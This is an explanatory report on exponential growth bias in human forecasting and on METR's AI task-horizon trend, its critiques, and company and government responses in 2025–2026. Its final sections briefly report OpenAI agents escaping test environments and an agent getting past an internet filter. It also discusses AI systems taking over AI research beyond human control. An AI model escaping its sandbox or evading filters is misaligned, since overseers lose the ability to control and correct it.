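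Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that more data did not help. Presenting growth as a shrinking series did. Population growth, for example, can be presented as the shrinking amount of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht series that shrank exponentially, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 five years later. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. In a shrinking series, most of the change has already happened in the numbers people can see, and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero.

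During the pandemic, scientists widely cited the 1975 experiment as evidence that people cannot understand exponential growth. According to a later critique, some of them had cited it without reading it, and its design had serious flaws that nobody had noticed in 45 years.

One weakness of this kind of task is that small misjudgements compound. Someone who thought the index was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.7 would predict about 7,600, only a third of the correct answer. But a prediction below a tenth of the correct answer is hard to explain as a small misjudgement, because it implies a factor below about 1.7, and every number in the series is more than double the one before.

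Growth this fast is also unusual. On a graph where the value 148 is 10 centimetres high, 22,026 would be almost 15 metres high. Timmers and Wagenaar themselves concluded that continuing a rising series was too hard a task to reveal differences between people, and compared it to testing strength by asking everyone to lift 1,000 kilograms.

Some low answers may have been sensible, because real exponential trends usually flatten. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that people have learned to expect this. Timmers and Wagenaar asked their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, but people may not be able to ignore an expectation that is usually right.

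### Predicting COVID-19 cases

In 2020 researchers could use the spread of coronavirus, a real exponential trend that mattered to their participants. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run in the second half of March with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small tasks.

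Participants in the first study estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the whole period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The figures had already been published, however, so the study partly measured how closely people had followed the news.

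In the second study, half the participants first read a short text explaining that many people wrongly assume linear growth and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were closer to the actual curve, and they supported social distancing more. But only this half was told the doubling time, so the text gave them a fact as well as correcting a bias.

The third study removed that problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants predicted the number of cases on day 15, but half of them first estimated it for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. That half's final predictions were 2.7 times those of the other group. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024), but the article does not report the size of the difference.

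In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study with German political science students in November 2020. They expected less bias because the students had recently taken school mathematics and had heard about exponential growth for months. Of the 124 students they analysed, 63 were told only that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March. The other 61 were also advised to double the number every three days and could write down intermediate steps. This second group's average estimate for 9 April was 142% higher than the first group's, an effect nearly as large as the American one.

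The effect on the students' opinions was weaker. Of four measures, only contact restrictions gained significantly more support (p = 0.037). Support for closing restaurants and requiring masks barely changed, and the small difference for teaching partly online could have been chance. With four outcomes tested, one is fairly likely to look significant by luck, so this result only modestly supports the claim that correcting the bias changes people's political views. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-analysed the American data and suspected that 10 to 15% of those participants had answered carelessly. In a task like this, random answers tend to be too high, so they would not cancel out.

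The "correct" answer to the German question was 1.6 million, because 50,000 doubles five times in 15 days. The United States actually had roughly 460,000 confirmed cases on 9 April 2020, since growth had slowed after people began to stay at home. A student who guessed 500,000 would have counted as biased, even though the guess was close to the actual number. These experiments therefore measure how well people can calculate what would happen if nobody acted, and are a poor test of how well people predict epidemics.

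Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, recruited participants from many countries through the same website. They showed participants several weeks of case numbers and asked them to predict the numbers some weeks ahead. The predicted curves bent upwards much less than the real ones. People who showed this bias were less likely to follow the World Health Organization's safety advice, less alarmed when others broke the rules, and more trusting of their government. This does not establish that the bias made them careless, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might both predict fewer cases and ignore the advice.

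The bias was stronger in countries where the epidemic had lasted longer, which is surprising if experience helps people understand exponential growth. People there may have seen restrictions slow the virus and expected the slowing to continue.

*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (Banerjee and Majumdar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that compared four ways of correcting the bias. One group made its predictions in several short steps, as in the American study. Two others received feedback on their errors, one as numbers and the other as graphs, and the fourth saw a range of forecasts from a statistical model. Short steps helped, but the feedback and the model forecast each reduced the bias significantly more. The corrections also made participants less optimistic about the economy and less willing to make a risky investment. The benefit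 of seeing a model's forecast is unsurprising, but it is relevant to policy because ministers with scientific advisers usually have such forecasts too.

### Growth rates, doubling times and time gained

The clearest evidence on how the presentation of growth matters comes from *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021). On 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele questioned students at Swiss universities, mostly in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, and excluded anyone studying science, engineering or mathematics. They asked about a hypothetical country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. They gave 116 students the daily percentage growth and 111 others the doubling time, and asked both groups to answer without a calculator.

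The two descriptions are equivalent apart from rounding. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, from 974 to 974 × 2^10 = 997,376. If they double every eight days, they reach 974 × 2^(30/8), or about 13,100. Measures that slowed the disease from the faster rate to the slower one would therefore avoid about 984,000 cases.

| Question | Growth as described | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who guessed too low |
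|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| | Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| | Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | From 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| | From every 3 days to every 8 | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

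For fast growth, the median answer was 17 times higher when students heard a doubling time than when they heard a percentage. This is probably because many people can divide 30 days by three and roughly double a number ten times in their heads, but few can multiply 1.26 by itself 30 times. The median of 256,000 equals 1,000 doubled eight times, so some students may have used the right method but stopped two doublings early. Someone given a percentage can easily make the mistake of adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, which gives a total of about 8,600.

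Students did worst when asked how many cases the measures would avoid, which is the question a government faces. They did worse than their own other answers implied, since the number avoided is the difference in cases between the fast and slow epidemics. Among students who saw this question first, the typical estimate was only 37% of that difference when they were given percentages and 14% when they were given doubling times. Students who had already estimated the two epidemics separately did much better, at 69% and 81%. Showing both curves in a briefing before discussing a policy's benefit should therefore help.

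Schonger and Sele also asked about the benefit in time gained, with much better results. In their first report of the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), the median student judged this correctly. The fast epidemic reaches a million cases after ten doublings of three days, or 30 days. The slow one needs ten doublings of eight days, or 80 days, so the measures gain

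10 × (8 − 3) = 50 days

The time an exponential takes to reach a given level is proportional to its doubling time, so someone who reasons linearly gets this calculation right.

Whitty's estimate of when London's intensive care beds would fill used a similar framing. Time gained may not persuade people, though, because fifty days may sound like a small gain from closing schools and restaurants. It is a small gain unless somebody uses the time to build up testing or develop a vaccine.

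### Logarithmic and linear graphs

An exponential trend forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so it should be easy to extend. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots with linear or logarithmic axes and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. But people reading a logarithmic graph must also convert the line's height back into a number.

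Many people find logarithmic graphs difficult to read. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed participants the total number of coronavirus cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked for predictions up to ten days ahead. People who saw logarithmic graphs predicted less accurately, thought the virus less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. Explaining the axis reduced these effects but did not remove them. In another experiment, by Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020), about 84% of those who saw a linear graph of deaths could answer a basic question about it, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one.

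Linear graphs can also mislead, because the early part of an exponential looks flat on them. For the general public, plain numbers may be better than linear or logarithmic graphs. Banerjee and colleagues found that people underestimated growth less when they saw past cases as numbers instead of a graph, which agrees with the higher β for numbers in 1975. For specialists, the logarithmic graph is still the best tool for spotting a change in doubling time. Mathematical training may help here even if it doesn't protect people from the bias at first, since some evidence suggests that people with more training gain more from having the graphs explained.

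### Experts and officials

Lammers and colleagues note that earlier studies found the bias even in people with mathematical training or experience of growth processes. In one of these studies, Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer found in 2009 that both experts and laypeople misjudged the long-term effect of economic growth. The people who know the least also tend to be especially confident in their forecasts.

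Being aware of the bias is not enough to avoid it. When Schonger and Sele asked their students how others had answered the fast-growth question, 83% of those given percentages and 91% of those given doubling times said that most others had guessed too low. Most of the students had also guessed too low themselves. These students might later become judges, doctors or ministers, but they were answering alone and from intuition. An expert at work can use a spreadsheet, and the habit of using one is probably more useful than a better intuition.

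None of the experiments described here tested serving ministers or their advisers, and none asked about AI. If the results carry over, METR already reports its main figure in the form people understand best, a doubling time. People could still make large errors. A task horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months would reach 32 hours after 35 months, while someone who added an hour every seven months would expect six. AI specialists have made wrong forecasts too, but a low forecast can also come from a reasonable belief that the trend will slow.

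### What the bias can explain

The bias matters most when a quantity will double many times before anyone has to decide. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, students who were given an epidemic's doubling time made a median estimate that was slightly too high when the epidemic was slow, with fewer than four doublings, but nearly three-quarters too low when there were ten.

Misjudging exponential growth explains very little about why governments were slow to respond to rising carbon dioxide. The concentration in the air rose from 337 ppm in 1979 to 357 ppm in 1992. Someone in 1992 who extended that rise in a straight line would have expected about 409 ppm in 2026, less than 5% below the actual 428 ppm. Even that forecast would have given governments good reason to cut emissions, and those that understood the projections were still slow to act.

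COVID-19 is a more plausible case of people misjudging exponential growth, because ten doublings took only about a month. The public probably underestimated how many infections the first few hundred cases would lead to. But the British advisers calculated the curve. They went wrong mainly because they used too long a doubling time and planned on the assumption that the epidemic could not be stopped, and no experiment on intuition tests either of those mistakes.

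The bias could still have influenced governments through their voters. Someone who expects 15,000 cases and then hears that the government wants to close every school will reasonably think it is overreacting, and ministers who foresee that reaction have a reason to wait. In both the American and the German experiments, support rose somewhat once people made higher estimates. But participants gave their opinions within minutes of the correction, so neither experiment could show whether the change lasted or affected what they did.

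## The AI task-horizon trend and the precedents invoked for it, 2025 to 2026

METR's chart of task horizons is the exponential trend people cite most often in arguments about AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying it for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off, and repeats the half-serious claim that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. People have compared it with Moore's law, the Keeling curve and the first weeks of COVID-19. Whether these comparisons work depends partly on how METR estimates a horizon and what a longer one means.

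### How METR estimates a horizon

METR combined three sets of tasks because no single test is both easy enough for the AI systems of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. The easiest set has 66 single steps from a software developer's work, each taking a person 1 to 30 seconds (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled human.

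According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI system then attempts the tasks, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

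AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. If t is the human time for a task, h the AI system's horizon and p its chance of success, then

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^k

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4, as the technology writer Naam shows in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. These figures imply that k is about 1, so halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. Mythos would then complete about 67% of eight-hour tasks and 89% of two-hour tasks.

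METR uses an AI system's release date only to place the estimate on the chart, not to calculate it, so the straight line on the logarithmic plot is not built into the method.

### From a seven-month doubling to a faster one

In March 2025 METR reported that AI task horizons were doubling about every seven months. The table's horizons come from Lee, and the doubling times between successive models are calculated from them.

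| AI system | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Growth is less even here than on METR's chart, which includes many more models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses METR's data to put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

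METR's January 2026 revision of the series, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had human completion times for only five of those 31. A LessWrong post on the revision, *METR time horizons*, put growth in the time horizon at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The original rate implied 3.3-fold growth a year.

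Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration in several other measures, and the acceleration seemed to begin with the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train these models to work through problems in steps. This training is easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so Epoch AI warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

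By then METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the 50% point, it needs tasks that the AI system fails, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its confidence interval was wide, at 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 would have given about 5.4 hours for February 2026, just inside that interval, so Opus 4.6 alone could not show that progress had sped up. The estimate for Mythos, 16 hours or more, made it much harder to argue that the old rate still held.

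METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research and warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

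The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's own staff were the judges in the first. But designing a good test is much closer to a researcher's job than fixing a program to a given specification, so these results are a reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general research ability.

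### The S-curve fit of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

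Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they had chosen its parameters to minimise that error, which depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same at four minutes as at three hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors are not directly comparable.

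Later models soon contradicted the fit. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of about three hours, so the fit's ceiling could hardly be above six hours. METR estimated the horizons of the next leading models at 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says the paper was debunked on the day it appeared, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models that day. That conclusion was premature, since the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was five hours, below the implied ceiling. The estimate for Mythos is stronger evidence against the paper. The S-curve failed by placing the inflection point close to the present, an error that Sandberg and colleagues found typical.

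Ge and colleagues had a second argument, which is harder to refute. They modelled the horizon as the product of two abilities, roughly

base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

where each follows its own S-curve. Base ability comes from training on more data with larger models, and on their estimate its growth began to slow in November 2024. Reasoning was newer and still taking off. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing almost exponentially until the last one levels off, after which only another breakthrough will sustain the growth. Moore's 1975 analysis of chip progress followed much the same reasoning.

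In this second model, the inflection point for reasoning is 6 June 2026. METR's November update did not show a plateau, but five months is too short a test because growth is fastest at an inflection point. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible but wanted readers to take the alternative seriously. They did not claim to have their own forecast.

Growth could also become faster than exponential. METR (2026) notes that a system able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon, which growth with a fixed doubling time never reaches. If such a system is possible, the doubling time must eventually shrink, as it did in the 1960 doomsday equation for population. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a shrinking doubling time in its model. METR warns that the model's forecast dates are highly sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks,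 on which there is little data.

### What a doubling of the horizon means

Nguyen and Fithian found that the same proportional increase in the horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems had solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

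Most of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 fell within that flat stretch, so METR's chart overstates progress in 2023 and 2024. Leading models have since moved above it, and each doubling now represents roughly the same increase in difficulty. Correcting for the flat stretch therefore makes the acceleration since 2024 look sharper. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

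Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for warming, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. That is a good reason to avoid calling one model twice as capable as another. It is less of a problem for the task horizon, because an hour of a programmer's work means something to an employer whether or not it matches a fixed amount of ability.

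The estimates of how long each task takes a human are another source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from a few people or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

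As with undercounted infections, a constant error of this kind shifts the dates but not the slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date it reaches a given level by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon is growing faster than the chart shows.

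Other critics accept the numbers but doubt that we can learn much about work from them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. He also considers the sample of humans too small and too closely connected to METR. METR's January 2026 note adds that most work that takes months requires collaboration. None of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person, so METR does not know whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

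Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar for work people have to rely on, and that the chart covers only software. A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, had argued a year earlier that if AI could do most tasks that take a person an hour, companies should already have been automating far more work than they were.

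### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their AI agents completed their researchers' actual tasks. Naam compared these figures with the benchmark trend. At an 80% success rate, the agents managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. The task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, were more than 100 times too high.

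Naam derived the six- and nine-hour figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests; METR did not measure them. In METR's sample, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, and Naam extended that relationship to newer models. His ratios therefore include any error in the conversion, as well as the difference between tests and real work.

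Some of the remaining gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the particular field may work up to ten times faster. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten would leave factors of three to four. He mentions this explanation but thinks the gaps are too large for it.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. According to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% figure, it is about 15 times the horizon suggested by OpenAI's result, a gap half as large as the one at 80%.

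Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so the gap between them is widening. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest the opposite.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could manage at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's formula to these four percentages gives about two doublings, or one every three and a half months, close to the benchmark's pace.

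Four percentages are weak evidence, and the two results cover different months. Both could also be right, because an agent can fail a ten-minute task when the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. Such failures would keep the 80% horizon short even while the agent improved at long tasks. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so no single horizon describes all of it.

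Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart against a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend and similar measures to very short timelines. The gap supports Hanania's view of AI's present state more than his view of its future. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings, so if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark, it is about 20 months behind. If it improves more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay will keep growing. The estimate of lead time therefore depends less on the size of the gap than on the growth rate in real work, for which there is less than a year of data.

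### Forecasts that missed in both directions

AI specialists have repeatedly misjudged this trend. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about three hours that month, and he lengthened his timelines. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post on METR's revision predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, and they could not keep doing so once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

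Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, instead underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2026 she expected that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Within weeks she had changed her mind, and she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026). METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, tasks that would take a person weeks or months, and had done better than most people expected.

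Ajeya Cotra's first forecast, a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, implied exponential growth but with too long a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so reaching 24 hours by then would have required a doubling about every six months. Her revised doubling time is 3.5 months, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

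Other specialists revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for an AI system that could take over all of AI research from around 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either.

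The AI 2027 scenario was too fast on task horizons, which it had reaching months by late 2026, far beyond even the generous estimates. But Lifland calculated that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. People could therefore cite the scenario as proof either that forecasters exaggerate or that they are too cautious.

Exponential growth bias explains little of this, because these people work with logarithmic charts all the time. They disagreed about whether the doubling time would stay the same. A wrong doubling time had also misled British advisers in March 2020. Revising forecasts quickly is also risky. Lifland moved his forecast by about three years mainly because of one report with a wide margin of error, and Zvi, who shares his alarm, worries that some people are now overreacting.

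### Moore's law, the Keeling curve and COVID-19 as precedents

The table compares the task horizon with the three trends that people most often set beside it.

| | Chip components | CO2 in the air | COVID-19 infections | AI task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | A count | A gas concentration | An estimate from tests, hospital admissions and deaths | A statistical estimate from test tasks |
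| Doubling time | 1 to 2 years | About 33 years, for the excess over 280 ppm | 3 to 4 days | 7 months, later about 4 |
| What drives growth | Competition and shared plans | Burning fossil fuels | Contact between people | Investment, and perhaps AI itself |
| Link to harm | None | Warming follows from physics, though its damage is less certain | About 1% of infected people died | Disputed |
| Who can stop it | Chip makers | Nearly every country | Governments and the public | A few companies and their governments |

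In The New York Times, Kevin Roose compared METR's chart with Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian note. An article in The Indian Express argues that an exponential curve lies behind every technological revolution, and that METR's curve may keep climbing as Moore's did for 50 years.

The comparison with the chip industry is strongest on what drives the growth. AI companies try to beat one another's task horizons and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, hoping to continue the trend. METR's chart may therefore be partly a self-fulfilling forecast, like the chip industry's roadmaps. But chip engineers knew which dimensions they had to shrink, and nobody has a comparable method for achieving the next doubling of the task horizon.

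The measurements differ too. Anyone with a microscope could count the components on a chip, while a task horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and which curve it fitted. Companies could raise their models' horizons by training on similar tasks, without making the models much more useful for other work. Ability at tasks with checkable answers could also keep improving while judgement lags, as transistor counts kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, and METR's November results may be an early sign of this.

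According to Nguyen and Fithian, Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's chart with the Keeling curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He argued that the curve showed concentrations rising rapidly and guided global strategy, and that METR's chart could do the same for AI risk.

Steinhardt's comparison is a proposal for how people should use the chart, and a shared, public series would be valuable. As a description, though, it makes the horizon look like a better measure than it is. Keeling measured a gas directly, and chemists elsewhere could check his results with their own instruments. A known physical process also connects carbon dioxide to warming, so Charney's panel could estimate the warming from a given concentration. There is no comparable way to estimate the harm from AI systems with a 100-hour horizon. The main argument that longer horizons are dangerous is that AI systems might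 take over AI research and improve faster than people could control. That depends heavily on judgement, which METR's chart doesn't measure well.

The rise in task horizons may be easier to stop than the rise in carbon dioxide, however. CO2 keeps accumulating even when emissions are flat, and every country emits it. The horizon at the frontier rises only when somebody builds a better model, and only a few companies can do that. If they all stopped, the horizon would soon stop rising, apart from gains from using existing models with better tools. Models that were already public would remain available. The Keeling curve also guided strategy less than Steinhardt's argument suggests, given how much emissions rose after governments had accepted it.

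Comparisons with COVID-19 are about how people respond. In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, considered what the pandemic implied for gradual, rather than sudden, progress in AI. People hoped that gradual progress would give them warning signs, time to learn and a chance to agree that there was a problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all three, and that most institutions had failed to use them. She wrote almost five years before METR published its trend, so her argument doesn't depend on task horizons.

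An epidemic is also the closest match for growth that feeds on itself, because infections cause more infections and AI may now be helping to build better AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. But an epidemic's feedback keeps its doubling time roughly constant until people change their behaviour or become immune, while feedback from AI research could shorten the doubling time. AI growth also needs chips, electricity and money, and companies cannot increase their supply of these as quickly as a virus spreads.

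Published horizons may lag behind the frontier, much as confirmed cases lagged behind infections, because companies have more powerful models they have not released. The delay matters less when growth is slower. With a doubling time of four months instead of three days, AI horizons take about nine months to grow as much as COVID-19 infections did in a week. Governments therefore have far more time to respond between doublings.

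In March 2020, British advisers could work back from the number of intensive care beds in London to the last useful day to act in the Covid-19 pandemic. A government can use METR's trend to estimate roughly when AI systems may complete week-long software tasks, but it cannot work out how much lead time is left, because nobody knows which task horizon, if any, marks a comparable danger level.

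## What companies and governments did about the AI trend, 2025 to 2026

A company can choose a danger level in advance and say what it will do on reaching it, though nobody can determine that level from METR's chart. Anthropic chose the point at which the pace of its own progress doubles, with AI responsible for much of the increase. In November 2026 it told prospective shareholders that it had reached that point. Most other major decisions that year had different triggers. OpenAI, for example, paused training after its AI agents escaped their test environments. President Trump rejected any slowdown.

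### The reasons decision-makers gave

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Rivals may be close behind | Competition |
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for the option of a coordinated slowdown | AI is speeding up AI research | Trend |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that falls short of new controls | Astra may reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules | Rule written in advance |
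| 12 August | Anthropic opens internal data to METR | It expects progress to keep accelerating | Trend |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | The July attack on Hugging Face | Incident, perhaps also a rule |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for an industry-wide slowdown | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Incidents and trend |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter | Incident |
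| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Trump does not want to "stifle" AI | None of these |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares its research threshold met | Expected future models and the overall pace | Rule written in advance |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks | A higher safety standard | Precaution |

The two decisions that rested mainly on a trend produced a proposal and an investigation. Neither slowed anything down by itself.

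Governments mostly used task horizons to monitor progress, and none has to act when the horizon reaches a particular length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By design, it makes no policy recommendations. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

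According to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in the United States through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress. Illinois has one such law.

### Anthropic's conditional pledges

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it said it would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic loosened its rule just as AI progress was accelerating, for the same reason that a country refuses to cut carbon emissions alone.

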